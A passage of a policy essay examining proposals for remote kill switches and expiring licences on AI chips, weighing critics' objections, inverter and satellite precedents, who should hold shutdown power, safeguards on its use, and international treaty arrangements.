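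Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another think tank, criticises the AI Kill Switch Act in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He thinks the government is very unlikely to be able to use the bill quickly against a cyberattack and much more likely to misuse it. He also expects a false baseline of safety, in which companies that might have competed to be safer only meet the government's standard. His most serious warning is that a mandatory kill switch for an information technology could let officials silence people. The article adds that a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly for this reason.

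Castro's comparison is the hardest of these arguments to answer, because he only asks the United States to accept the standard it applies to others. Thierer's claim about speed seems too strong for hosted models, since Fable 5 disappeared within hours of the government's order. The evidence offered for the false baseline he predicts is weak. Reason's example is the American drone industry, which needed approval to fly at all, whereas the bill would let companies release models without approval.

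### Which replies hold

Nvidia already has much of this power, since its customers trust it not to sign firmware that stops their chips. This only partly answers Nvidia's objection to a kill switch, because owners can now refuse a firmware release. A mandatory update or an expiring licence would take that choice away.

*The Chip Security Act*, by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, replies that software for verifying a chip's location would have no means of slowing or halting the chip. The fund describes software accurate to within about 50 miles and says that prototypes already run on H100s.

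That reply holds only as a defence of tracking. The fund agrees with Nvidia that chips should not have kill switches, but it overstates its case when it says the bill "explicitly forbids" them, because the clause it quotes is not a ban. Somebody with a separate kill switch can also still use location data to decide whom to cut off, roughly as SpaceX seems to have done in Myanmar.

Another reply is that an open, audited mechanism is not a backdoor, since a backdoor is hidden. The fund uses this argument to distinguish location checks from the Clipper Chip, which used secret algorithms and existed to let officials read private messages. A kill switch would not need to read anything either, so Nvidia's comparison is unfair in that respect. Publishing the design would remove the secrecy. Al Ramiah and colleagues, for example, want open-source designs for the secure processor that counts a chip's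 computation and the enclosure around it, so that every party can inspect them.

However, the Clipper Chip also created a central point of control, and so does a licensing key. Dividing the key among several holders would reduce that danger. Publishing the firmware's code does even less to prevent abuse, because people who can inspect the code still have no say in whose licences the authority refuses to renew. The authority would have to publish its decisions as well.

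Nvidia's exception for optional software that the user controls has also become harder to apply. Foreign neoclouds now have to run Fleet Intelligence, so they consent to it partly because they need the chips.

### What buyers have done, and what people predict

Nobody sells AI chips with a known kill switch, so there are no sales figures to show how buyers would react. Nvidia and Castro predict that a kill switch would drive customers away. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund predicts that location checks would increase exports, because officials could approve sales to countries they now consider risky. Even if that is right, it might not apply to remote disabling, which gives buyers another reason not to buy.

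Suspicion alone has reportedly turned some buyers away from Chinese solar inverters. In May 2025, a Reuters report carried by TechCentral cited two unnamed people who said that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. Such devices might let somebody switch off the inverters from abroad. The government had not publicly confirmed the discovery, but two people said that Florida Power & Light was trying to buy fewer Chinese inverters. The German solar company 1Komma5 said that it avoided Huawei's because the brand was associated with security risks.

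Deye's competitors also saw an opportunity in the shutdowns. On 19 November 2024, while owners were still complaining, EG4 Electronics and its partner Luxpowertek issued a statement promising customers transparency and reliable products.

The strongest evidence comes from the American communications equipment regulator, the FCC (2026), which added foreign-made power inverters to its list of security risks on 28 July 2026. One of its stated reasons was that foreign actors could disable equipment on the electricity grid. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, the listing bars new models with remote connections from the American market unless they get special approval.

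The rule lets importers keep selling models that already had approval, and Troutman Pepper Locke's *FCC Modifies Covered List Entry for Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026) explains that the FCC limited it in August to inverters designed to work with the public grid. Officials feared a remote shutdown, but they also wanted to reduce dependence on foreign factories. But the original definition of "foreign-produced" depended on the share of American content, not the maker's nationality, so it could exclude a German inverter as easily as a Chinese one. This supports Castro's warning that allies might not trust each other with such a power.

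Sales of Chinese inverters suggest that many buyers will tolerate the risk. Huawei alone supplied 29% of the world's inverters in 2022. A European manufacturers' association, which has an interest in the matter, estimates that more than 200 of the 338 gigawatts of solar power installed in Europe depend on inverters made in China. Buyers of AI chips have fewer suppliers to choose from, so most would probably stay with Nvidia at first. Leaving would become easier as other companies' chips improved, and Beijing's summons over the H20 shows that a government may encourage buyers to do so.

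Owners can also keep using a machine while blocking its maker's access to it. Utilities typically use firewalls to stop inverters from communicating directly with China. Some American farmers have installed pirated Ukrainian versions of John Deere's software to get around the company's restrictions on repairs, according to DW. A data-centre operator who feared a disabling update might similarly refuse all of Nvidia's updates, including security fixes.

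Nobody has measured how many operators would refuse updates out of distrust. In the earlier example, the maker could reach 900,000 chips and operators installed updates on 80% of them. If distrust reduced that to 60% for every update, another 180,000 chips would miss each security fix. The maker could promise to send fixes separately from restrictions, but operators would have to trust that an update labeled as a fix contained no restrictions. CNAS's design would get fixes installed by stopping any chip without the latest firmware, but making refusal impractical in this way would confirm the operators' fears.

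### Who should hold the power

| Holder | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Maker or provider | Knows the product and can act within hours | Acts for commercial reasons, or doesn't act at all |
| National regulator | Has a public duty and legal limits | Uses the power in trade or political disputes |
| Court | Hears evidence about particular people and machines | Too slow for an emergency, and limited to its own country |
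| Several states jointly | No state can act alone | Deadlock |

The three cases suggest that the maker is the worst choice to decide alone. Deye apparently used its power to enforce its own sales contracts against people who had not signed them. SpaceX ignored requests for months and then cut off thousands of terminals at once, and it did not have to explain either decision to anyone.

A month later, American prosecutors used a different procedure. The US Department of Justice's *New Scam Center Strike Force Battles Southeast Asian Crypto Investment Fraud* announced that the department was seeking warrants to seize the satellite terminals at one compound. According to the Stimson Center, the warrants also indicated that SpaceX should disable those specific terminals. Prosecutors had to persuade a judge, and the company only carried out the decision. This procedure would suit smuggled AI chips,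 because an authority usually has serial numbers and sales records to show a judge, and a delay of a few days matters little for a chip that has been missing for months.

A general halt would need a different procedure, because no court could hear the owners of a million chips within a week. A legislature would have to decide beforehand when a regulator may order a halt, and courts would review the order as soon as it took effect. When the chips are in other countries, even a careful national regulator would be disconnecting people who did not elect its government, and better procedure cannot fix that. Only joint control by several states, the one arrangement in the table that nobody has built, addresses this problem.

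### Limits on its use

A published list of triggers would stop the holder from inventing a reason afterwards. How well it protects buyers depends largely on its wording. Al Ramiah and colleagues would let an authority refuse a new licence if a chip was moved to a prohibited country, had links to a banned user, or came under new export rules. A buyer can avoid the first two triggers but cannot prevent a government from changing its export rules after the sale.

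The paper also proposes letting regulators lower the ceiling on training runs quickly, because developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing. The reason is sensible, but this would let officials extend their own power. Lowering the ceiling from 10<sup>25</sup> operations to 10<sup>24</sup> would make it apply to projects a tenth of the size. The law could set a minimum ceiling that only the legislature can reduce, or require some months' notice before a lower ceiling applies to work already under way.

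Graduated steps would limit the harm from mistakes. Deye's inverters could have displayed a warning for 60 days before they stopped, which would have given homeowners time to complain or buy a replacement. An AI authority could similarly slow a cluster or block only its largest jobs. But a warning would also give a guilty owner time to evade the shutdown.

Independent review requires a record of orders and a body that can reverse them. If the authority had to publish each order, with the number of machines and the reason, outsiders could notice if it kept disabling one company's or one country's chips. Giving the authority up to, say, thirty days to publish would protect investigations.

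An expiry date on a halt is hard to enforce, because an authority could illegally prolong the halt by doing nothing. Under the command design, the chips stay off until somebody signs firmware that restores them, and under the renewal design, until somebody signs new licences. Petrie's firmware licences carry no date, so a law could make the authority deposit the next licence for every chip with a court before a halt began. The court would release them when the order lapsed. This would not work with the circuits in *Embedded Off-Switches*, whose licences nobody can sign in advance.

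Exemptions for hospitals and other essential services are popular in principle. Nvidia's statement mentions its chips in CT scanners and air-traffic radar, but most proposals cover only high-performance data-centre chips, so many of those machines would be unaffected. Exempting a hospital that rents computing is harder, because a firmware licence covers a chip rather than a task. An exemption for the chip the hospital uses would also cover whoever rented it next. The cloud provider would have to reserve certain chips for essential work, and someone would have to check that it did.

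Requiring several states to sign has different effects on stop commands and on licence renewals. If a stop command needs signatures from three of five states, no single government can disable a rival's chips. If each renewal needs three of five, any three governments can stop every chip by refusing to sign, and if it needs all five, a rule meant to prevent abuse lets any one government do so. States that mainly fear an abusive shutdown should want renewals to need few signatures, while those that mainly fear secret licences should want many. A treaty would have to balance these concerns.

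### A state that refuses or withdraws

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose an international regime in which a treaty body or national regulators would issue the licences. An international or multilateral body would certify the hardware that caps computation and approve its firmware updates, so that no government could quietly weaken the restriction or add a new one. States that broke the rules could lose their licences, their access to chip-making tools, or both. Much of the proposal is based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which 191 states have joined.

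The best-known failure of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 under a clause that lets a state leave if extraordinary events threaten its national interests. Not all countries have recognised the withdrawal, but North Korea went on to build nuclear weapons. Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss this case and concede that the non-proliferation regime has struggled to enforce its rules against such states, but they still consider it the most successful model available.

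Expiring licences would give an AI treaty one advantage over the nuclear one. A state that left would keep its chips, but with 6.8-day licences and no spares, they would all stop within a week. A government that prepared could weaken this threat by saving licences before announcing its departure, keeping some chips without a licence check, or working openly on defeating the check. The paper rates the tamper resistance of firmware licensing as low.

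If renewals needed all five signatures and one signatory left and took its key, the remaining four could not license their own chips.

The pause proposal does not solve the problem of a state that never joins and makes its own chips. There would be no licence to revoke. Trade restrictions would remain, but they would give that state more reason to become self-sufficient. Under the nuclear model, serious violations go to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can each veto any penalty.

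Other proposals would penalize refusal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that an international agency had found compliant. This might persuade a country that has to import its chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) doubts shared export controls of this kind because they appear difficult to protect against a member that later decides to break the agreement. One large exporter that left could supply every state the others had excluded.

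A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), relies on consolidation and monitoring. Governments would gather AI chips into a limited number of declared facilities, register each chip's location and serial number, and give at least 14 days' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified that it had been destroyed. Governments would also try to keep AI chips apart from other computers, so closing a facility would interrupt less unrelated work.

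Monitored facilities don't need a signing key that a foreign government could steal, lose or misuse, which should make them easier for a suspicious state to accept than a remote kill switch. But the chips would be on that state's territory. If it expelled the inspectors, the other members would know how many chips it had and where they had last been, but could not turn them off.
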